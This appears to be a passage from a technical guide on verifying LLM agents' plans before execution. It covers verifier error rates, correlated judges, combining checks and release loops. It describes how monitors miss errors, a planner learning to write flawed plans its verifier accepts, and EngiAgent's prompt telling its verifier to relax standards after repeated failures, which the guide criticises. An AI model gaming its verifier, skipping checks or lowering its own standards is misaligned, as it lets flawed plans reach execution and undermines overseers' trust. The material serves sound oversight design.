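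The calculation treats the plans as independent trials, which they may not be. In VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues found that most false rejects came from checkers that rejected every solution to a task. False accepts can cluster too. Suppose the 300 flawed plans are 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, and the planner makes the same mistake on every attempt at a task. The operator then has closer to ten trials than 300, and seeing no false accepts in ten trials is consistent with a false-accept rate of up to 26%. It's better to collect a few plans for each of many tasks.

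Flawed plans are also slow to collect. Getting 300 of them means generating and labeling about 3,000 plans if the planner is right 90% of the time, or about 30,000 if it is right 99% of the time.

### Why planted errors won't do

An operator can get 300 flawed plans in an afternoon by damaging correct ones. For example, a program could swap two random steps in the correct database plan, which might put the copy step before the stop step. Most judges would notice that, but they might miss the early restart, which the planner proposes because it looks sensible. A verifier that misses errors that look sensible could catch all 300 planted errors and still accept every flawed plan the planner writes. The risk is greatest when the verifier and planner are the same model, because models are especially likely to accept their own wrong answers.

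Mahmud measured the difference on 42 designs, each with two faulty versions. One version had an error that a language model made in code meant to be correct, and the other had an error planted by a program that changed a single operation. The twelve reviewers missed 28 of 504 real errors (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a planted error stands out from the normal code around it, while a model's own error sits in code that the model wrote to look right. Both tests used the same correct versions, which the reviewers rejected about equally often, so planted errors distorted only the false accept rate.

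Training on planted errors has a similar weakness. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained to correct planted errors did much worse on their own errors. For Gemma and Llama models, the gap was more than 40 percentage points.

When a planner rarely fails, the operator can test the verifier on errors that the planner makes under conditions designed to cause mistakes. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how researchers test for invented statements, places such errors between natural and planted ones. One dataset gets them by withholding information that the model needs. For the database, the operator could give the planner harder moves, with three services writing to the old database instead of one. The planner would still make these errors itself, but the mix may differ from the usual one, so the operator should report them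 separately.

Planted errors can still show that a verifier is bad, for example if it accepts the plan that deletes the old database on day 29.

### When the labels are wrong

A few wrong labels can make a good verifier look much worse than it is. For the travel tasks in *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), three people checked whether 100 requests were solvable, and their majority agreed with the published label on 97, which is a good result for labels. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong on 1,000 plans from the planner that is right 90% of the time. Then 27 of the 900 correct plans are labelled "flawed", as are 97 of the 100 flawed plans. A perfect verifier accepts those 27 correct plans, so its false accept rate appears to be 22% (27 of the 124 plans labelled "flawed").

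Mahmud found this problem in his own data. In six of his initial 120 pairs of designs, the "faulty" version worked exactly like the correct one and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. These six pairs accounted for half of the errors the reviewers seemed to have missed.

Programs that supply labels also need testing. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, reports 28 defects in the program that was meant to check the agents' work. The researchers had first blamed the model for all but one of them. They discovered one defect when three models separately produced identical results that differed from the reference, which turned out to contradict an example in the specification. Models can also agree because they share an error, so such agreement is only a reason to investigate.

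Even widely used planning tests have such problems. Google's Natural Plan asks models to schedule meetings and plan trips, and supplies one reference answer per task. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues inspected the tasks by hand in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), after their models did well on calendar tasks and badly on trip tasks. Some calendar tasks had valid answers other than the reference. In the trip tasks, the reference answers counted a travel day as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini counted it only for the city of departure. Three days in Paris and three in Rome would therefore be a five-day trip in the reference answer and a six-day trip in the models' answers.

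This convention may have greatly affected the scores. Judged against the reference answers, GPT-5.4 solved 5.3% of the trip tasks and Gemini 3 Flash solved 98.4%. La Malfa and colleagues don't report how GPT-5.4 counts travel days. But the two models scored within a point of each other on meeting planning (85.3% and 84.4%), so it seems more likely that they counted travel days differently than that they differ in planning ability.

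*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) reports a related fault in the trip tasks. Many itineraries met every constraint but scored zero because they visited the cities in a different, equally workable order. Such faults don't necessarily average out over many tasks. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) found that when a problem has several solutions, a model tends to return the same one each time, and on calendar tasks that answer is usually the earliest free slot. If the reference lists a later slot, the model loses the point almost every time.

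If the labels in a test call valid plans flawed, a verifier that correctly accepts those plans will have its verdicts counted as false accepts. The remedy is to check each plan against the stated constraints rather than one reference answer, and to write down conventions such as how to count a travel day.

### Judging the same plans again

The reference answers in Natural Plan are written in ordinary language, so La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5 mini decide whether each plan matched its reference. They then had it judge the same GPT-5.4 results three times, for the three Natural Plan tasks and four others. Differences in its verdicts made GPT-5.4's success rate vary by 12 percentage points on meeting planning and by an average of 6.8 points over the seven tasks. For plans from the researchers' own system, which combines GPT-5.4 with a classical planner, the average variation was 3.7 points.

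These are changes in the total, so they understate how many verdicts changed. If the judge newly accepts five plans and newly rejects five others, the success rate stays the same. The judge also had a reference answer to compare with, which a verifier of new plans won't have.

An operator testing a model judge should run it several times on each plan, count the errors across all runs, and report how many plans received mixed verdicts. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. When Mahmud asked each of three reviewers for five verdicts on every design, the reviewers gave the same verdict all five times on 93 to 94% of the designs, and taking the majority verdict made none of them more accurate.

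### When the planner changes

A better planner makes fewer mistakes, but a verifier may find the remaining ones harder to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested this with 15 language models, from small open ones to GPT-4o. Each model answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged answers from all 15 without seeing the correct answer, giving 225 combinations of answering model and verifier. The researchers measured false accepts only on questions that every model had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, because otherwise the strong models' errors would have come mainly from the hardest questions.

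Nearly all the verifiers caught a smaller share of errors when the answers came from stronger models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B's false accept rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, was 32% for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 83% for those from Qwen3 32B. Correct answers from stronger models were slightly more likely to pass than those from weaker ones.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes each model makes. A weak model contradicts itself, gets simple sums wrong or never states an answer. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong conclusion. They used GPT-4.1 mini to check nearly 99,000 wrong answers for superficial mistakes, and it found fewer in those from stronger models. The early restart is more like a strong model's error, since the plan is complete and orderly but wrong about one fact.

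Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same company, and models tend to accept errors like their own, which may explain part of the drop from 68% to 17%. This can't explain the whole pattern, which held for verifiers from several companies. The pattern also held for two verifiers that reasoned at length before giving a verdict. The study used questions, not plans, and its models are now old, so the exact rates won't apply to a current planner.

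Task difficulty also mattered, mainly for false rejects. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems they rejected correct answers that differed from their own wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a false reject rate of 49% on the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% on the easiest. A company that starts giving its planner harder tasks therefore needs to measure the verifier's error rate again, even if both models stay the same.

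Error rates can also differ between two planners of similar strength. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored judges by 1 − *a* − *r*, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On mathematics questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 when judging one small model and 0.67 for another. On biology questions, it scored 0.18 and 0.53 for the same two models, respectively.

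If another company hosts the verifier's model, the verifier can change without the operator doing anything. Kim and colleagues date each of their results for this reason, and warn that changes in hosted models can affect comparisons between results collected months apart.

It's tempting to save on labels by keeping the old error rates and watching how many plans the verifier accepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for this. If the verifier accepts a share *A* of all plans, the estimated share of correct plans is

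(*A* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*)

For the planner in the first example, this gives (0.875 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.9, which is right. But the formula works only while *a* and *r* stay the same.

Suppose a company replaces a planner that is right half the time with one that is right 90% of the time. The verifier's false accept rate rises from 32% to 83%, as it did in the mathematics test, while its false reject rate stays at 5%. The verifier now accepts 93.8% of plans. If the company still uses the old error rates in the formula, it gets (0.938 − 0.32) / 0.63 and concludes that the new planner is right 98% of the time. It also concludes that fewer than 1% of accepted plans are flawed, but 8.8% are. The company could discover the mistake only with a new set of labelled plans from the new planner.

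## Combining several checks

An operator whose verifier accepts too many flawed plans can add more verifiers and let the executor start only when all of them accept the plan. Each added verifier can only reject plans that the others accepted, so false accepts go down and false rejects go up. False accepts go down less when the verifiers miss the same flawed plans.

### If every check were independent

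Suppose a share *p* of the planner's plans are correct and no check ever rejects a correct plan. Each check accepts a share *a* of the flawed plans, and a miss by one check makes a miss by the next neither more nor less likely. Two checks then let through *a*² of the flawed plans, and *k* checks let through *a*ᵏ. The accepted plans are all the correct ones, *p*, plus the flawed ones that got through, (1 − *p*)*a*ᵏ. The chance that an accepted plan is correct is therefore

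*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*ᵏ)

Suppose half of the plans are correct, and each check passes every correct plan and independently misses 30% of the flawed ones. A plan that passes one check then has a 76.9% chance of being correct. The chance rises to 91.7% if it passes two checks and 99.8% if it passes five.

The pattern is easier to see in odds. Before any check, the odds that a plan is correct are 1 to 1. Each check removes 70% of the remaining flawed plans, which multiplies the odds by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Aksu's *Odds Law* (2026) extends this to checks that also reject some correct plans, where each independent check multiplies the odds by the share of correct plans it accepts divided by the share of flawed plans it accepts. A verifier that accepts 95% of correct plans and 20% of flawed ones multiplies the odds by 4.75.

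### Flaws that keep getting through

The false accept rate is an average, and some flaws are much harder to notice than others. A judge might accept the early restart nine times in ten and almost never accept a plan that copies the records before stopping writes. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) therefore lets *a* vary from plan to plan. A flawed plan with rate *a* still passes *k* checks with probability *a*ᵏ, but the formula must now use the average of *a*ᵏ over all flawed plans, which is larger than the average rate raised to the power *k*.

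Suppose half of the flawed plans pass a check 60% of the time and the other half never pass. The average pass rate is 30%, so if the checks were independent, 9% of flawed plans would pass two. Instead, 18% do (36% of the first half), because the first check removes every plan with an easy flaw and leaves only plans that this verifier is bad at judging. Similarly, a flawed plan that has passed five checks has probably passed because of the kind of flaw it contains, so a sixth check is much less likely to catch it than the first check was to catch an average flawed plan.

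Han describes the overlap with the correlation ρ between two verdicts on the same flawed plan. It is 0 if the verdicts are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With *a* now standing for the average rate, the usual definition of correlation gives

ρ = (share of flawed plans that pass both checks − *a*²) / (*a*(1 − *a*))

The share of incorrect plans that pass both checks is *a*² + ρ*a*(1 − *a*). With *a* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, this is 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.153. If half of the plans are correct, the chance that an accepted plan is correct is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.153), or 86.7%, compared with 91.7% if the checks were independent.

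Calculations for more than two checks require an assumption about how the rates are spread out, in addition to their average and correlation. Han uses the beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, *u* and *v*. Under this assumption, a flawed plan that has passed *j* checks passes the next one with probability (*u* + *j*) / (*u* + *v* + *j*). An average of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3 correspond to *u* = 0.7 and *v* = 1.63. The last column of the table follows from this formula.

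| Checks | Accepted plans that are correct, if independent | Accepted plans that are correct, with correlation 0.3 | Flawed plans that pass the last check, of those that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

The two calculations give the same result for one check, so testing a single verifier doesn't reveal the difference. With five checks, an operator who assumes they are independent expects about one in 400 accepted plans to be flawed, but gets one in 21.

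These figures come from a model whose inputs Han chose, and Han tested the method only on simulated verdicts. An operator can measure the correlation for a real verifier by having it judge each of the planner's flawed plans twice. If the verifier accepts 30% of the time on average and accepts 31 of 200 flawed plans (15.5%) both times, the correlation is (0.155 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.31.

### Blind spots set a ceiling

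The beta distribution has no flawed plans that pass every time, so reliability in the table keeps creeping towards 100%. A true blind spot stops it short. If 5% of flawed plans pass every check, then however many checks the operator adds, at least 5% of the flawed plans remain. With half of the plans correct, the chance that an accepted plan is correct can't exceed

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 95.2%

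Together, these checks can multiply the odds that a plan is correct by at most 1/0.05, or 20. A better planner raises the maximum probability that a plan passing every check is correct. If 90% of plans are correct and all the checks still miss the same 5% of flawed ones, that maximum is 99.4%. But the share missed may rise above 5%, since stronger models' errors tend to be harder to catch.

The ceiling on the share of accepted plans that are correct is much harder to measure than the correlation. Han simulated one verifier that always accepted 10% of the flawed plans and another that accepted each of those plans with probability 0.97 on each check. When half of all plans are correct, the ceiling is 91% for the first verifier and 100% for the second. Their results looked nearly the same with five verdicts per plan, and the difference became clear only with 50.

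### When another check does harm

In the cases so far, every correct plan has passed. If the checks also reject some correct plans, adding another check can lower the share of accepted plans that are correct. Han gives an example in which the checks accept an average of 30% of flawed plans and 67% of correct ones, and both rates vary from plan to plan. The last column is a further calculation from the same inputs.

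| Checks | Accepted plans that are correct, if independent | Accepted plans that are correct, in Han's model | Correct plans that pass every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 67% |
| 2 | 83.2% | 75.1% | 46% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 78.7% | 18% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 75.1% | 6% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 62.3% | 1% |

Reliability peaks at five checks because most of the flawed plans left by then are ones the verifier rarely catches, while few correct plans are so obviously right that it almost never rejects them. The sixth check accepts 78% of the remaining flawed plans but only 76% of the remaining correct ones, so reliability falls. Operators can make the same comparison on real data to decide when to stop. Another check helps only if, among the plans accepted so far, it accepts correct ones at a higher rate than flawed ones.

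At the peak, with five checks, only about one plan in nine passes, counting both correct and flawed plans, so the planner would have to write about nine plans for each one the executor receives. The assumed false reject rate of one third is about what the checking programs written by GPT-6 Astra had in Yin and colleagues' test.

### How much real judges overlap

Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and their most common answer counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391.

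Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes, borrowing a formula from survey research. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges, in the sense that their average verdict is about as uncertain. For the nine judges this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As *k* grows, the value approaches 1/φ, so no number of judges with this correlation would be worth more than about 2.6.

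The panel decided by majority vote. It did only slightly better than its best member on one set of questions, and worse than that member on the other three.

| Questions | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| More plausible explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
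| Better of two replies (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison slightly favours the single judge, because an operator needs labelled cases to find out which judge is best. The unanimous verdicts are closer to a rule that requires every check to accept. On the first set, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Ambiguous pairs explain only part of the overlap between judges. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

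Adding more judges did not help either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked 32 models the same three kinds of inference questions and found that together they were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes.

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) more directly measure the rule in which all must accept. They altered a number or a name in true statements and asked three small open models, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, whether each statement was correct. For one type of alteration, all three accepted the false statement 3.1 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For the other type, the ratio was 18.1, although the correlations were nearly the same (0.402 and 0.368).

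The judges' individual error rates can explain such a difference, because the same correlation increases shared errors by a larger factor when each judge is more accurate. In Han's model with a correlation of 0.37, three judges that each accept 40% of false statements all accept the same one 2.8 times as often as independent judges would. If each accepts only 10%, the ratio is about 25, because three independent judges would almost never be wrong together.

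A common way to save money is to consult an expert only when the judges disagree. Zhou and Lin point out that this can't catch an error that all the judges make. If all three judges approve an early restart, the plan goes to the executor without expert review.

Even a different type of judge may fail on the same cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three strong language models on 83 cases that Jev, a decision model, had confidently judged wrong. The language models' median answer repeated Jev's error in 82 of them. The cases were chosen because Jev had failed on them, and some of the reference labels may be wrong, so the figure doesn't show how often the judges' errors coincide overall. But it suggests that confident errors, which are the most dangerous, are widely shared.

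None of these studies used plans. On the questions they did use, the judges had only the text to go on, which is when shared misconceptions matter most.

### Making the checks less alike

Kohli's results offer little support for adding model families to a panel as a remedy. The average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine judges were worth. These results are compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that models are better at judging answers from other families, because a verifier from another family may help to catch the planner's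 errors even if a third and fourth family then add little.

Choosing judges by their measured errors works better. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five and seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two. This raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25 to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate but duplicated each other's errors, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. They chose the swaps using questions with known answers, so an operator would have to test the new panel on other cases.

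Checks can also differ in which part of the work they examine. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had GPT-5 mini look for errors in 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems. In their best method, the model first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and one objection is enough to reject it. Compared with a single check, the share of flawed proofs caught rose from about 66% to 82%, while the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 92% to 85%. (The 66% follows from the published summary score.)

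This method checks each line of a proof up to three times. If each check had independently missed 34% of flawed proofs, only about 4% would have passed all three, but 18% did. The checks therefore often missed the same flawed proofs, even though they covered different stretches of text. They still worked better than repeating the same check. When Gemini 3 Pro used its own objections to improve its proofs for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it earned 17 of 42 points with twelve checks of the whole proof and 22 with the divided method, which also used a quarter fewer tokens. Taking the majority verdict of repeated checks hardly improved error detection.

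Some of the extra rejections were justified. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that were labeled correct in the dataset but rejected by GPT-5 mini, and found serious errors in 10 and minor errors in 6. With a smaller model, Qwen3 30B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The "any objection rejects" rule therefore needs a judge whose objections are usually valid. For the database move, the operator could have one check follow the orders, another compare each step with the table, and a third look only at what can't be undone.

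A stronger judge reduces false accepts. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured this on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to hard mathematics questions. GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while two stronger judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, accepted 5 to 9%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected about 15% of the correct ones.

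New evidence had a larger effect than new judges. When Zhou and Lin gave their three small models a trusted reference for each statement, they observed no case in which all three accepted a false statement. They call this a best case because the references were known to be right. When an ordinary text search supplied the references, the models accepted fewer false statements than they did without references, but they also accepted fewer true ones.

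Running a program gives a different kind of evidence from a judge's opinion. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven judges decided whether 3,241 pieces of code were correct. The majority was right in 82.4% of cases and the best single judge in 87.2%. Running a fifth of the available tests, without a judge, gave the right answer in 87.6% and took 49 milliseconds, compared with 5.7 seconds for one call to a judge. The comparison favours the tests because code counted as correct if it passed the full set, so a partial run could never reject correct code.

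Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the test result. Under majority voting, this can change the verdict only when the judges split four to three, and 370 of the panel's 569 errors had wider margins. When every check must accept, a program can stop any plan, even one that all seven judges approved. An operator who adds a program to a panel of judges should therefore give the program a veto.

A checking program can repeat its own mistakes too. Running it again on the same plan adds nothing, and running it on a new plan for the same task may not add much. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, used rule-based programs to check eight answers from one small model to each of 24,998 mathematics questions. The correlation between a checker's errors on answers to the same question was 0.53, which makes eight answers equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Part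 of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the questions. Still, if a checker wrongly rejects a correct plan because of how it is written, it may well reject the planner's next correct plan for the same reason.

Human experts can find errors that no automatic check catches, but few companies can afford to have them read everything. Rajput and colleagues compared experts with extra verifiers in a simulation without language models. A simple classifier answered questions, a simulated verifier with a large blind spot checked the answers, and the classifier then learned from the rejected ones. After eight rounds, 25% of the delivered answers were wrong. Using four verifiers with separately placed blind spots reduced this to 14%, while simulated expert review, which gave the true answer for a random 40% of cases, reduced it only to 22%.

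The simulated audits did poorly because most of them checked cases the verifier could already judge. The four verifiers did well partly because Rajput and colleagues placed their blind spots independently. The 14% is probably optimistic, since real judges' blind spots are not independent. The researchers suggest auditing the cases where the verifier is least certain but haven't tested this. Such audits would miss the confident, unanimous errors that Zhou and Lin and Kohli found in real models.

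Random audits can also reveal that a checker is missing errors, a use that a simulation of error rates doesn't capture. In an experiment with real models, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen2.5 7B on corrections to the answers that GPT-4o mini had rejected. GPT-4o mini judged about 3% of the delivered answers to be wrong throughout, but the true figure ranged from 14 to 32%. An operator would not have noticed the gap without some labels from outside the system.

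### Spending a fixed budget

A check that catches many flawed plans may still be a poor purchase if the checks already in place catch the same ones. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VSTRESS*, propose ranking each possible check by how much information it would add to the verdicts already collected, minus a margin for uncertainty, divided by its cost. The operator buys the best one, ranks the rest again, and stops when none adds enough. Their own measurements give the rule little support, since the pairs of checks with the fewest shared errors in their results also have the highest correlations. The idea rests on simple accounting, though, and an operator can apply it as follows:

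1. Set aside part of the budget for experts to label a random sample of accepted plans.
2. Collect labelled plans from the current planner, and keep those that the existing checks accept.
3. Run each candidate check on these plans only, and count the flawed ones it catches and the correct ones it rejects.
4. Add the check that saves the most after its costs, including the cost of false rejects.
5. Repeat with the plans that still pass, and stop when no candidate saves more than it costs.

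Suppose the first judge is the verifier from the earlier example, which accepted 855 correct plans and 20 flawed ones out of 1,000, and the operator is considering two further checks. All figures here are invented.

| Candidate | Caught, of all 100 flawed plans | Caught, of the 20 that the first judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from another family | 78 | 2 |
| Program that simulates the plan | 50 | 12 |

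The second judge looks better when tested alone, but adding the program is worth far more. If a flawed plan costs the company $5,000 in lost orders, the program saves $60,000. If it also rejects 5% of the correct plans because its table is slightly too strict, and each false reject costs $200 of an engineer's time, the false rejects cost about $8,600 in total.

Eight flawed plans and 812 correct ones remain. If the second judge caught one of the eight, it would save $5,000, but its false rejections would cost about $8,100 at the same rate, so the operator should not add it. With so few flawed plans left, catching one more could reverse that decision, so the operator should label more plans before turning down a cheap check.

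The order of the checks doesn't affect which plans pass, provided that no check receives another's verdict. It does affect the total cost, because a plan that fails the first check never reaches the others. The program should therefore run before the first judge, even though the operator bought the program second.

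## Dividing the work among planning, verifying and executing agents

A rejected plan usually goes back to the planner, which writes another one, and the checks run again. An accepted plan goes to an executor, which might not follow it. The operator therefore has to decide who can release a plan, what feedback the planner gets after a rejection, when to stop retrying, and what to do if the situation changes during execution.

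### The release loop

For the database move, the loop could work like this:

1. The planner submits a plan. An ordinary program stores it under a version number, along with the version of the specification it has to meet.
2. Each verifier returns "accept", "reject" or "can't tell", with its reasons.
3. If every required verifier accepts, the program releases that version to the executor.
4. If a verifier rejects the plan, the program sends the objections to the planner, which can submit a new version.
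5. After a fixed number of rejections, or if a verifier can't tell, an engineer decides.

Neither the planner nor the executor should be able to release a plan, because either could then skip the check to get on with its task. The verifier shouldn't edit the plan, because it would then be judging its own work.

Each retry gives a flawed plan another chance to get through. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of flawed plans, and the planner can produce only flawed plans for a certain task. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one plan passes is 20% after one attempt, 49% after three and 89% after ten. Verdicts on similar plans tend to agree, which slows this rise. But the planner also reads the objections, and may learn to write flawed plans that this verifier accepts. A sound program checker never accepts a flawed plan, so the operator can allow many more attempts.

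Retries also stop helping after a point. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes HEART, a system in which a verifier checks the result of each step after execution. If a result fails the check, the planner gets an explanation and plans again. Every role used the same small model, Qwen3 8B. The researchers varied the number of new plans allowed on two sets of tasks: ToolBench, which involves calling real web services, and NESTFUL, where the output of one call becomes the input of the next.

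| New plans allowed | ToolBench tasks passed | NESTFUL call sequences fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 15% |
| 1 | 51.4% | 27% |
| 2 | 65.9% | 42% |
| 3 | 75.1% | 44% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 44% |

A limit of three makes sense for HEART. An operator with a different planner can make the same table from past tasks, but should add the number of flawed plans released at each limit, because that number can keep rising after the number of successes levels off.

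Detailed objections helped GPT-4 repair its Blocksworld plans but not its graph colourings, so it is worth testing whether sending them helps for each kind of task. If the verifier rejects a plan because the table of actions is wrong, no new plan will help, and the objection should go to whoever maintains the table rather than to the planner.

### A model proposes, outside critics decide

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loop in which a language model generates candidate plans and outside critics test them. "Hard" critics test correctness, for example whether each action is possible, the timing works and there are enough resources. They can be simulators, software tests or validators such as VAL. "Soft" critics test style and preferences, and may be language models. The loop releases a plan once all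 the hard critics accept it, even if a soft critic rejects it.

A critic can return a bare "try again", one fault, every fault, or a suggested repair. A controller combines the critics' responses into the planner's next prompt. It can pass them on in turn, have a model summarise them, or word the prompt so that the planner tries a different kind of plan. The last option helps when the planner keeps making variations of the same mistake.

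People take part at two points. Once per domain, an expert reviews the table of actions, which a language model may have helped to write. Once per problem, the user fills in whatever the request left out. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep people out of the loop because repeated prompting takes too much of people's time and because of the Clever Hans effect, in which a person who knows the answer unintentionally steers the model towards it. Kambhampati adds that prompting by hand is of doubtful use to anyone who can't check the answer.

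In the database move, an engineer might see the early restart and tell the planner to think about orders placed after step three. The revised plan would probably be right, but the planner could repeat the mistake on the next move, with a different engineer. Adding the missing precondition to the specification takes about as long, and the precondition then applies to every later plan.

With VAL as the critic, the loop raised an older model's success rate to 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds, and to 70% in a logistics domain. In Mystery Blocksworld it reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a workable plan. On a set of travel tasks, the best earlier method had solved 0.7% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding critics and up to ten rounds of prompting raised this about sixfold, to about 4%. A sound critic guarantees that any plan it accepts meets its rules, but not that the model will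 propose such a plan.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has outscored the best classical planner on competition tasks, which weakens the claim in the paper's title. But the design doesn't depend on that claim, and even Gemini's score counted only plans that VAL had accepted.

A more lasting objection, which Kambhampati and colleagues concede, is that a classical planner is far more efficient than this loop whenever the task fits the planner's notation. They reply that real tasks often include requirements no single planner can express, while adding another critic is fairly easy. They compare this to planning a space mission, where each specialist can say only that they have no objection from their own point of view.

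But a flaw that no critic checks for will get through. If no critic tests the thirty-day rule for old records, they will all accept the plan that deletes the old database immediately. Kambhampati and colleagues used a language model, with light human supervision, to list the critics that the travel tasks needed. A model that misses the rule when it plans may also leave it out of this list.

Some requirements are also hard to assign to either hard or soft critics. The company's promise of fair warning is a real commitment, but no program can judge whether a message keeps it. An operator can let a model make that judgment and block the release if the message fails. The guarantee then covers only the requirements that the programs test, and the model will delay some good plans by wrongly rejecting them.

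### Loosening the criteria after repeated rejections

A loop of planning and verifying can get stuck if the verifier keeps rejecting plans. *EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by making the verifier more lenient. The system solves engineering problems, such as scheduling power stations, by dividing the work among agents that analyse the problem, write a mathematical model as code, verify the code, run it and evaluate the result. Its verifier compares the code with the original problem, so it checks a model of the problem rather than a plan.

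After more than five failed verifications in a row, the verifier's prompt instructs it to relax its standards and ignore technical details. After more than eight, the prompt adds "Only judge as mismatch when fundamental errors exist". Even the basic prompt instructs the verifier to treat the removal of strict constraints as a welcome compromise if the problem might otherwise have no solution. The stated reason for this leniency is to help the system converge and prevent long, wasteful retry loops. However, the paper's main text describes the verifier as strict and says that it forbids arbitrary deletion of fundamental constraints.

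That is a real problem, and EngiAgent's results are good. With GPT-4o, it found feasible solutions to 34 of 53 problems, compared with four for the best earlier method. Across three models it produced 105 numerical solutions, and calculations and human experts confirmed that 101 of them met all the constraints. Removing the verifier altogether led to many more infeasible solutions. However, no experiment removed only the loosening, so we don't know whether it helped.

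A general argument against it is that a task is more likely to be hard for the planner if its plans keep being rejected. Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy and the rest are hard, and the planner gets 90% of plans right for easy tasks but only 10% for hard ones. The verifier accepts 95% of correct plans and 20% of flawed ones, so it rejects 12.5% of plans for easy tasks and 72.5% for hard ones. If the verdicts are independent, a task has a 79% chance of being hard after two rejections in a row and is almost certainly hard after six.

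The seventh plan is therefore correct only about 10% of the time. If it passes at the usual standard, it has a 35% chance of being correct. This policy relaxes the standard when plans are least likely to be correct. If the verifier now accepts every correct plan and 60% of flawed ones, a seventh plan that passes has only a 16% chance of being correct.

The criteria may be at fault instead. In VerifierBench, most false rejects came from checkers that rejected every solution to a task, so retrying could not have helped. The requirements can also contradict each other. Suppose the company allows the shop to stop taking orders for at most ten minutes, but the copying takes twenty. No plan can both meet this limit and keep writes off until the switch. A lenient verifier might accept restarting writes early as a reasonable compromise, even though the manager might prefer to close the shop for half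 an hour at four in the morning.

A run of rejections should therefore go to someone who can change the specification. If a criterion is wrong, that person corrects it for every plan, and the verifier rechecks the plans it rejected. Otherwise the criterion stays the same.

EngiAgent addresses stuck loops without lowering the standard. Its coordinator sends each error to the agent most likely to have caused it, whereas a fixed pipeline follows the same sequence every time. This raised the share of problems that got a feasible solution by 17 percentage points with GPT-4o, 11 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 with DeepSeek-V3.

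### Which model should have which role?

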